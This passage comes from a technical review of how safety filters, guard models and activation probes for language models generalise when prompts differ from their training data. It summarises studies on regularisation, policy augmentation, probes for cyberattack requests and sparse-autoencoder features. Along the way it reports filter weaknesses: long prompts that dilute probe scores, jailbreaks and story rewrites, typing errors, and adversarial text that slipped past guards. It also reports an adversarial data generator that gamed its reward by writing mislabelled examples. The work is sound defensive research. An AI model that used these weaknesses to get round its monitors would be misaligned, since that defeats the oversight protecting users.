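In the example, the two features always agree, so nothing in the training data can separate them. Real shortcuts usually fail on some training examples, and then the penalty can do active harm. Suppose that the shortcut agrees with the label on only 90% of the training examples, while the true signal always does. With unlimited data, least squares now gives these results (again an illustration):

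| $\lambda$ | Weight on shortcut | Weight on true signal | Output, shortcut right | Output, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $y$ | $y$ |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.79 | $0.96y$ | $0.62y$ |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | $0.80y$ | $-0.21y$ |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | $0.42y$ | $-0.29y$ |

Without a penalty, the filter does not use the shortcut. With $\lambda = 1$, it misclassifies every item for which the shortcut indicates the wrong label. The shortcut has three times the scale of the true signal, so it can produce the same output with a third of the weight and therefore incurs a smaller penalty. Stopping very early would have a similar effect, because the first step of gradient descent from zero is in the direction $(2.4, 1)$, which mostly increases the weight on the shortcut.

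Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general result of this kind for linear regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setup, the label depends only on true features and noise, but spurious features are correlated with the true ones. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious features, they keep an item's spurious features and replace its true features with those of an unrelated item. Their measure, $C$, is the covariance between the model's output on this modified item and the original item's label. Any such covariance can only come from the spurious features.

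With no penalty and enough data for a unique solution, $C$ is zero on average. As $\lambda$ increases from zero, $C$ rises, and it falls back towards zero only when the penalty is so strong that all outputs shrink towards zero. The error on fresh data from the same source first falls with $\lambda$ and then rises. Bombari and Mondelli show that under certain conditions, chiefly that examples greatly outnumber features, the $\lambda$ with the lowest error lies in the range where $C$ is still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on data from the training sources will therefore choose one that makes the filter rely somewhat on the shortcut.

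The same analysis links a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the feature's simplicity. A spurious feature that varies mainly along a few strong directions, like a plain blue background behind a boat, is easier for the model to learn. Scrambling this structure in photographs of boats and trucks reduced the model's reliance on the background.

Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem for larger networks. In experiments on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, a two-layer network with more parameters than it needed still relied on colour or background when $\lambda$ was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a simplified model of such a network, with many fixed random features, behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty even if the developer sets none. The proofs assume squared error and well-behaved data, so they don't directly cover a classifier trained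 on a language model's activations.

### When weight decay changes the rule

A network with several layers can express many different rules that fit the same data, and weight decay can change which one it learns. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or if its parentheses are properly nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on unseen strings of the same kind as the training data. The researchers also tested them on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which satisfy the first rule but not the second.

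Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay used the counting rule instead. The first-symbol rule would have failed on half of the invalid training strings, so the 18 models can't have been using it on the training strings. The researchers suggest that these models picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it only on familiar strings, and that weight decay removes such leftover rules.

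This is good evidence that a penalty can change behaviour on new data, which the linear example might lead one to doubt, but the change isn't necessarily an improvement. The study treats nesting as the correct rule, and by that standard the first-symbol models got about 55% of the new strings right and the counting models got none. Weight decay had replaced an erratic rule with a consistently wrong one. It also favoured different rules at different depths, nesting in two-layer models and counting in three-layer ones. The developer of a filter couldn't have predicted this from tests on the training sources, where both rules have the same score. The models had at most about 153,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to guard models.

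### Varying the policy during training

A developer can also regularise through the data, by adding examples on which the shortcut fails. The harmless lookalikes in PIGuard's training set did this for trigger words. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, apply the same approach to the policy text that many guard models receive with the prompt. If the policy is the same in every training example, the model can ignore it and still get the labels right.

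They first tested whether existing guard models adapt to a new policy, using 2,333 prompts about risks in financial services. Llama-Guard-3-8B had an F1 of 0.77 on a familiar general policy and 0.65 on the financial one. Its general-purpose counterpart, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had 0.83 and 0.81. Both models were tested on the same prompts, so harder prompts can't explain the guard's larger drop. Safety training apparently made the model worse at following an unfamiliar policy. The guard did worse than its counterpart on the financial policy in four of the five pairs they tested, though by only 3 points for IBM's Granite models. The exception was the smallest Llama guard, which did slightly better.

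Augmented Policy Training (APT) changes the policy in two ways. Category deletion randomly removes one to five risk categories from the policy in each example. The policy for a harmful prompt always keeps at least one category that the prompt violates, and the model has to name the categories that remain. Guideline editing uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the policy, or add a category, so that a prompt the original policy allows becomes a violation. Truly harmless prompts keep their label. The same prompt can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, so the model can't get both right without reading the policy.

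The augmented training set has 48,192 examples. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune two small models and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on the original data:

| Model | F1, familiar policy | Precision, financial | Recall, financial | F1, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no safety training | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| with plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
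| with APT | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no safety training | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| with plain fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| with APT | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

On the financial policy, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model matched Granite-Guardian-8B (0.83) and beat ShieldGemma-9B (0.70) and Llama-Guard-3-8B (0.65). Its performance on the familiar policy did not drop. APT also made the model better at naming the violated category on the financial test, raising F1 to 0.39 from 0.02 with plain fine-tuning.

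The extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. When Liu and colleagues duplicated the original examples to match the training set size, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Category deletion alone gave an F1 of 0.77. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, presumably because it only turns allowed prompts into forbidden ones. The two together gave 0.83, and shuffling the order of the categories as well made no difference.

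The results for Gemma are weaker. APT only brought Gemma's F1 on the financial policy back to about where it was before any safety training. On Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests that mixes familiar and new categories, APT lowered Gemma's recall from 0.64 to 0.57 but raised Llama's from 0.62 to 0.78.

Some of Llama's improvement may also come from flagging more often. On the financial test, its false positives (counted by wrongly predicted category) rose from 4 with plain fine-tuning to 59 with APT. Llama-Guard-3-8B had 115 by the same count and a recall of only 0.55, so the small APT-trained model is clearly better than Llama-Guard. But the comparison with plain fine-tuning doesn't include recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at the low false-positive rates that operators need.

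### Generating difficult examples

Another approach is to generate the examples that a filter finds difficult. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, did this at Apple with a filter of 300 million parameters. They trained the filter on a mixture of three public datasets and measured its loss on each training example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss, since these were likely to be errors or outliers. From the rest, they kept the examples with above-average loss and used them to fine-tune a generator with 7 billion parameters. The generator wrote 10,000 new examples, on which they trained the filter further:

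| Test set | Source in training data? | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | yes | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| WildGuard | yes | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
| OpenAI Moderation | no | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| HarmBench | no | 0.839 | 0.874 | – | – |

AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) measures ranking and, like AUC, needs no threshold. It is uninformative for HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts. The changes on the two new sources are small but positive, and the rise in AUPR on OpenAI Moderation suggests that the ranking itself improved there. On ToxicChat, the ranking improved but F1 fell by 11 points, so the scores probably moved relative to the threshold.

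Ilin and colleagues then tried to make the generator more adversarial through reinforcement learning, with the filter's loss as the reward. On ToxicChat, AUPR fell to 0.776 after one round and 0.694 after two, and F1 fell to 0.470. The generator had learned the easiest way to produce a high loss, which was to write examples that didn't match their labels, such as unsafe text labelled safe. Training on these teaches the filter to misclassify text. Difficult examples evidently help only if their labels are checked.

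In a separate experiment, they generated a million variations on existing prompts and kept only those whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were close to those of real ToxicChat examples. Training on the selected prompts gave an AUPR of 0.79 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.56 for the unfiltered set. This is a large gain, but the selection makes the training data more like one known source. It therefore addresses the in-distribution gap and might even make the filter less general.

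### Weight decay in large language models

Developers of large language models nearly always use weight decay, but not to prevent overfitting. They usually train on each piece of text about once, so each example is new to the model. The training loss therefore already estimates the loss on fresh data, and there is almost no in-distribution generalisation gap to reduce.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, looked for another explanation. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found that weight decay lowered the final training loss, which a penalty against overfitting wouldn't normally do. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so a step of a given size changes them by a larger proportion, as if the learning rate were higher. When they removed weight decay and adjusted the learning rate to compensate,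 they reproduced the whole loss curve, but only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, the less precise 16-bit format standard for such training, runs without weight decay broke down at a learning rate of 0.001, while runs with it stayed stable.

Weight decay improves generalisation when a network trains on the same data repeatedly. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image network for a fixed number of steps on sets of between 10,000 and 5 million pictures, which ranged from 500 passes over the smallest set to one pass over the largest. On the small sets, the network fitted every training example with or without weight decay, but its test error was lower with weight decay. They conclude that weight decay works by keeping some randomness in the training steps, which steers the network towards functions that are less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Smaller weights don't seem to be the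 direct cause, because runs that ended with the same training loss and the same size of weights had different test errors, depending on the learning rate earlier in training.

### Why language models dropped dropout

Dropout has a similar history, except that developers stopped using it. The original 2012 proposal dropped half the features, BERT and GPT-2 dropped 10%, and the LLaMA report doesn't mention dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) for a single pass over the data, with and without dropout. The models trained without it had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

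They nevertheless kept dropout on when fine-tuning BERT for question answering, because this took more than one pass over the data. The reasoning predates the current models. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed a dropout rate that starts at zero in the first pass and rises with each repetition. *No Train No Gain* (2023) likewise says dropout is known to work for language models trained on repeated data, and notes that training typically ends before one full pass over the available text, even for the largest models.

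### Stronger penalties when data is scarce

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text, allowing repeated passes over the data. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters made the models overfit. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on held-out text than one with 600 million.

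They then tuned the weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. The models made 8 to 16 passes. With these settings, larger models were consistently better. This agrees with theoretical work on regression, in which a well-tuned penalty removes double descent.

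This is probably the clearest recent evidence that a classical remedy still works on large networks. But Kim and colleagues tuned and judged their models mainly by the loss on held-out text from the same source, so the finding is about the in-distribution gap. They also report gains on question-answering and science benchmarks, but they got those with a recipe that also averages several models, so the gains can't be credited to weight decay alone.

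### Which case do filters resemble?

Filter training is much closer to the repeated-data case. Liu, Baldini and colleagues made five passes over their 48,192 examples. Ilin and colleagues made 20 passes when comparing model sizes and kept the checkpoint with the best validation results, which is a form of early stopping. Kramár and colleagues made 1,000 passes to train their probes. What language model developers do is therefore a poor reason to leave out dropout or set weight decay at 0.1 when training a filter.

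Training a guard model with the stronger setting might do very little, though. Liu, Baldini and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 128 examples, which makes five passes about 1,900 steps. In the usual version of weight decay for Adam, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. A setting of 0.1 would therefore shrink them by about 0.2% over all of training, and even 3.2 by only about 6%.

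Shrinking the weights towards zero may also be the wrong aim for a guard model, because they start from a language model that already follows unfamiliar policies fairly well. A penalty on moving away from that original model would fit the problem better. Sharma and colleagues used a penalty of roughly this kind, which keeps their classifier predicting the next token, but they don't offer it as a remedy for distribution shift.

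Few studies seem to have directly tested any of these penalties on safety filters under shift. Fomin's seven failed fixes include none of the four standard methods. If Bombari and Mondelli's result carries over to probes, the best $\lambda$ under LODO should be smaller than the best $\lambda$ in cross-validation. This would be easy to check, because retraining a linear probe takes little computation.

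## How simple can a probe on a model's activations be?

A probe can be very simple if the prompts it screens resemble its training data. When the prompts are much longer than those it was trained on, the number of trained parameters matters less than the rule for combining the scores of individual tokens. In Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, by Kramár and colleagues, some probes trained on short prompts missed nearly all the attacks in very long ones, and a better combining rule fixed most of the problem. Limiting a probe to a few interpretable features also keeps it simple, but has usually made it generalise worse.

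### From token scores to a verdict

A probe has to turn the activation vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of a prompt's $n$ tokens into a single number. It can use only the last token, whose activations can carry information about everything before it, or it can score every token and combine the scores. The mean-pooled linear probe takes the average:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

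An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more. In the Gemini study, a small two-layer network first converts each $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$ of 100 numbers. Each of several "heads" then has two trained vectors, $q_h$ to set the weight of a token and $v_h$ to score it:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{hj}\,(v_h \cdot y_j), \qquad a_{hj} = \frac{\exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(q_h \cdot y_i)}$$

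The weights of each head add up to 1 over the whole prompt. The rolling-window probe computes the same kind of weighted average, but only within windows of 10 consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest one. For a single head:

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

A fourth design, MultiMax, drops the averaging. Each head takes its single highest token score, and the probe adds these up.

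With activation vectors of length 4,096, the linear probe has about 4,100 trained parameters and a ten-head attention probe has about 420,000. The rolling-window probe has the same number as the attention probe, because its window length is fixed in advance.

All of these probes are small next to a guard model, but their inputs come from a much larger network, so "low capacity" only partly describes them. Kramár and colleagues take their activations from halfway through the language model, so even a linear probe may be able to tell who is poisoning what, if the model has already computed it by that point. Training few parameters limits how much a probe can memorise, but it doesn't limit which features the activations contain, including those that identify a dataset.

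### Test data built to differ

The probes in the Gemini study read prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a difficult task because such requests resemble legitimate security work, such as asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and also resemble ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues chose their data so that the test would differ from the training data in several known ways:

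| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | one Google product | another product, no coding | another product, only coding |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Conversations of several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Very long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | yes |

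No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets. Each long prompt is a short request surrounded by whole code repositories, so the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful request comes at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The same weighted average of error rates sets each probe's threshold and summarises its test results. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on security questions. However, the published test errors fit a weight of 2 for misses instead of 5.

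The training set has only 3,175 items, fewer than one for every hundred parameters of the attention probe sketched above, so it is surprising that 1,000 passes over it caused so little overfitting. A likely reason is that each pass processed all the data at once and made a single small step, so 1,000 passes are only 1,000 steps. That is fewer than Liu, Baldini and colleagues took to fine-tune their guard models in five passes. Weight decay can't be the reason, because at the settings used it shrinks the weights by only about 0.03% over the whole of training.

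### What happened on very long prompts

The table compares probes on short and long prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself in the last row, working from a written instruction:

| Filter | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
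| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling windows, scored by MultiMax | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

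The two linear probes have the same number of parameters and the same training, and differ only in use. The second takes the highest value of a moving average of the token scores, in which each new token gets half the weight. That change cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%, and of known jailbreaks missed from 70% to 3%, so the linear token scores evidently contained the signal. But the second probe flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. Its published weighted error is worse than the first probe's, but would be better if calculated with the stated weights.

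Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed its problem with length, so it already had enough capacity. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit into the accelerators' memory. The two rolling-window probes came close to the same result when trained only on short prompts. Their exact order means little, because they probably missed only seven and four attacks out of 231. That total is inferred from the percentages for long attacks, almost all of which fit it.

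Doubling the number of MultiMax heads raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 8% to 82%. Some of this increase may be due to chance, since results for MultiMax probes varied a lot with the random seed. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses less weight, which leads to stricter thresholds, the share rose from 3% to 23%. The larger probe was still far worse, and its results on short prompts did not reveal the problem, since it had missed fewer short attacks than the smaller one.

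### Why averages and maxima both fail

A small invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose that harmless tokens have scores scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a harmful passage consists of 50 tokens with a score of 4 each. Suppose also that an attention probe has learned to give the harmful tokens 150 times the weight of the others. Typical outputs are then:

| Combining rule | 100 tokens, harmless | 100 tokens, with passage | 1,000,000 tokens, harmless | 1,000,000 tokens, with passage |
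|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Attention | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Highest token | 2.5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

The mean works on the short prompt, where the harmful passage makes up half the text, but in the long prompt 999,950 other tokens dilute the passage. With attention, the same dilution still happens, but only in longer prompts. The 50 harmful tokens have a combined weight of 7,500, which is enough to outweigh 50 harmless tokens but not a million.

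The highest token score can't be diluted, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce an extreme score by accident. At a million tokens, the harmless and harmful prompts produce the same output, well above any threshold that suits short prompts. Adding heads can make this worse. If every head's maximum on harmless text rises by about 2.4 between the two lengths, the sum rises by 24 with ten heads and by 47 with twenty, while the threshold set for short prompts stays the same.

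Averaging over 10 tokens before taking the maximum removes most of the high scores that occur by chance, because ten neighbouring tokens rarely all score high by accident. The passage's score stays high, so a threshold of 2 or 3 would work at both lengths. In real text, neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, so the benefit is smaller than in this example. The selected probe still flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.7% of harmless short ones.

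### Architecture, random seeds and a cascade

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times with different random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median architecture and by 0.8 points on average. With typical seeds, the best architecture's error was 3.9 points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe's, which is 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed and about five times the average gain.

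Some of the 3.9 points may be due to poor tuning. On a separate collection of public datasets, the linear probe trained with the same set-up had a median AUC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression had 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings chosen for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure on long prompts, since the same probe caught 86% of the short attacks.

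They also tried an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe that uses maxima, much like MultiMax, with extra penalties on the weights. Its weighted error was 2.53%, about the same as for the rolling-window probes. But the search's feedback included some long prompts, so this result doesn't purely reflect generalisation from short ones.

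Finally, Kramár and colleagues combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe's score determines the classification if it is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Flash classifies the prompts in between. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, so nearly all the cost comes from the prompts passed to Flash. The best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. It passed on 8% of prompts according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. Passing on more prompts raised the error again, so the probe must correctly classify some prompts that Flash gets wrong. But the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and the best thresholds were chosen on the test data, which makes the cascade's error look slightly lower than it should.

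### Sparse features as a simplicity constraint

Sparse features, which Fomin also tried, offer a different kind of simplicity. Many of the features that a sparse autoencoder produces have a recognisable meaning. Most tests, however, have contradicted the hope that a probe limited to a few of these features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with logistic regression on the last token's raw activations, across 113 classification tasks. Each sparse probe used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Sparse features gave no consistent advantage, even with as few as two training examples or with randomly flipped labels, where a simplicity constraint should help most. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, raw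 activations generalised better overall.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with training sentences in English and test sentences in French. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, because it responds to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The feature's meaning was clear and relevant to the task, but specific to English.

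To test whether accidental features caused the loss on shifted data instead, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top-ranked one. The AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On a third, it seems to have fallen by 0.077 (they write that it rose, but conclude that the task needs all eight features). The gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so most of that loss came from features that were relevant but didn't generalise.

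Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a gain from combining information across tokens can be mistaken for a benefit of sparsity. Sparse probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention over all tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that sparse features beat ordinary activations on safety-related data, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its baselines used only a single token.

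Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, ran the test closest to a real safety filter. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 and tested them on a shifted set, drawn from other datasets with new jailbreaks. This set also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as one to list synonyms for its key words. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on fresh data from the training sources and 0.999 on the shifted set. Sparse probes with enough features were also nearly perfect on the training sources, but distinctly worse on the shifted set.

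They then removed the limit on the number of features by training linear probes on activations rebuilt from all the sparse features. The AUC of these probes was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on the training sources and 0.048 on the shifted set. The conversion to sparse features had itself apparently discarded information that mattered only under shift, and a developer who looked only at the in-distribution result would hardly have noticed the loss.

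Sparse features did help Smith and colleagues clean the data for their near-perfect linear probe. By inspecting the features, they discovered that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other differences in format before the comparison. The cleaner data is probably part of why their probe did better than Fomin's linear probe, which fell to 0.912 on new datasets.

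In a reply, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that such experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, rather than really testing sparse autoencoders. He saw no strong reason to expect better generalisation even from a perfect set of features. He thought a fairer test would have a person choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a clear gap still counts against the method. Both points seem right, but the hypothesis Marks describes is the interesting one for filter design, and the results so far count against it.

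*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) suggests one reason for the failures. Mei and Ma took 1,000 prompts and either surrounded them with other text or made small edits to punctuation and wording. In all 27 autoencoders, added context and formatting changed the features more than the small edits did, even though the request was the same. Jailbreaks often surround a request with other text in this way. In two safety classifiers built on sparse features, 20 of the affected features accounted for 43% and 56% of the contributions to the change in score. The experiment didn't include classifiers on raw activations, so it doesn't show that those are steadier.

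Some results do favour sparse features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI, found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that sparse features beat raw activations when little computation is available at the time of use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes on sparse features, trained on synthetic text to detect personal data, generalised to real text much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result is plausible, though, because single features may capture concrete things like names and addresses well, whereas harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts.

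### Restrictions that match the shift

The rolling-window probe relies on the assumption that harmful content is concentrated in a short passage and that the amount of surrounding text is irrelevant. This assumption restricts what the probe can learn without removing any parameters. It is correct when a prompt gets longer, but has little relevance to other distribution shifts. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the rolling-window probe missed 3%, but for attacks rewritten as stories the figures were 43% and 42%. In conversations of several turns, where the harm can build up gradually, the rolling-window probe still missed 26% of attacks.

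The restriction does not help when text length does not shift between training and test data. On 12 public datasets where training and test data came from the same distribution, Kramár and colleagues found that the plain attention probe had a median AUC of 0.975, against 0.969 for attention probes scored by MultiMax. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares rules for combining tokens on texts of at most 512 tokens in 20 domains. The average AUC was 0.952 with the last token, 0.885 with the maximum over tokens and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens. A developer who had only short texts would reasonably choose the last token.

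Probing only a single token can make a probe vulnerable to typing errors. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a combination of common typing errors reduced the recall of single-token probes by 12 points at a false positive rate of 1%. Probes that combined several positions lost half a point or less when the errors were in one place, but still lost about 4 points when the errors were spread through the text.

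Learned attention isn't reliably better than a plain average either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did worse than a mean-pooled linear probe, especially on long responses. Harmful examples were rare in the training data, so the attention probe probably had little chance to learn which tokens to weight. Stronger weight decay and better class balance narrowed the gap on long responses but didn't close it.

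A developer therefore has to know which distribution shift to expect before choosing how to restrict a probe, and can't learn this from ordinary validation data. The validation set in the Gemini study contained no long prompts, and the attention probe and the rolling-window probe performed almost equally well on short attacks, so distinguishing them required a test with long prompts.

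## Do smaller or pruned guard models generalise as well as large ones?

Small guard models often do about as well as large ones on familiar kinds of prompt. On less familiar text, the larger version of a guard model usually does better, but training on more varied text can remove most of the difference. Pruning, which shrinks a trained model by deleting parts of it, can make it less accurate on rare cases while barely changing its average accuracy. Size here means the total number of parameters a filter runs, not just those trained for the task.

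### Fourteen guard models on one benchmark

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 open models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 79,331 texts, 55% of them harmful. A version of Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, while the two largest models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 67% and 75% of the harmful texts. The false positive rates in this table follow from the published recall and precision:

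| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as harmful | 4 billion | 84.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 31% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 63.6% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as harmless | 4 billion | 46.8% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 7% |

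Harsh and colleagues ranked the models by recall and counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmful. Counting it as harmless would move the model from first place to tenth, so the ranking depends heavily on how readily each model flags text. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because at a false positive rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard still catches nearly twice as many harmful texts as gpt-oss-safeguard, which is five times its size.

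The choice of labels probably explains some of the rest. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text with automatic toxicity scores, supplies all the harmless items and 73% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the toxic texts from this collection, but 92% of the harmful requests from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, a similar set. The benchmark counts a miss whenever a guard model lets profanity through, even if the model's policy permits swearing. EthicalEye, a toxicity detector with only 270 million parameters, had the highest recall on profanity (92%) but caught 19% of the violent texts. A difference in policy is a less convincing explanation for gpt-oss-safeguard's misses, because Harsh and colleagues gave it the benchmark's own categories as its policy.

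Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guard models can't settle whether size helps, although they conclude that size doesn't predict performance. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of size was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. If the score is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts passed, the correlation rises to about 0.6. Leaving out the three smallest models, which detect rudeness, hate speech or toxicity rather than harm in general, changes it to about −0.3.

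### When the smaller model wins by guessing

Comparing two sizes of the same guard model removes some of these problems. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for two families, using a benchmark of over 100,000 examples from real policies in eight domains, such as finance, law and cybersecurity. The benchmark pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. The smaller model scored higher in both families. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485 with 1 billion parameters and 0.423 with 8 billion, while Granite Guardian had 0.774 with 3 billion and 0.749 with 5 billion. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation.

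The Llama Guard result is much weaker than it looks. About half of the examples are harmful, so a filter that flags half of them at random has a precision and an F1 of 0.5. The published recall and F1 imply that the smaller Llama Guard's precision was close to 0.5 in every domain, so it was apparently no better than random flagging. The larger version had a precision of about 0.98 on cybersecurity and caught 70% of the harmful examples. It did badly on law and on the EU's AI Act, where most of the examples it flagged were harmless. This pulled its average below that of random flagging, but a developer of a cybersecurity filter would still prefer it.

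The Granite result could be due to the choice of threshold. On legal examples, the 3-billion-parameter version caught 74% of the harmful ones at an FPR of about 11%, and the 5-billion-parameter version caught 51% at about 1%. With its threshold raised to match the larger model's FPR, the smaller model might catch fewer harmful examples than the larger one. Kang and colleagues also left ShieldGemma out of the comparison because both versions performed poorly, but the 9-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 than the 2-billion-parameter one in all 12 areas of the benchmark.

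In a separate test, researchers added adversarial text to harmful examples that five strong filters had all caught. The additions got 93% of the examples past the larger Granite Guardian, 65% past a filter built on GPT-4o, and 20% past WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o is presumably by far the largest of these models, so size didn't guarantee resistance to attack. The test included only one size from each family, so it can't show whether a larger WildGuard would have done better.

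### Five families in several sizes

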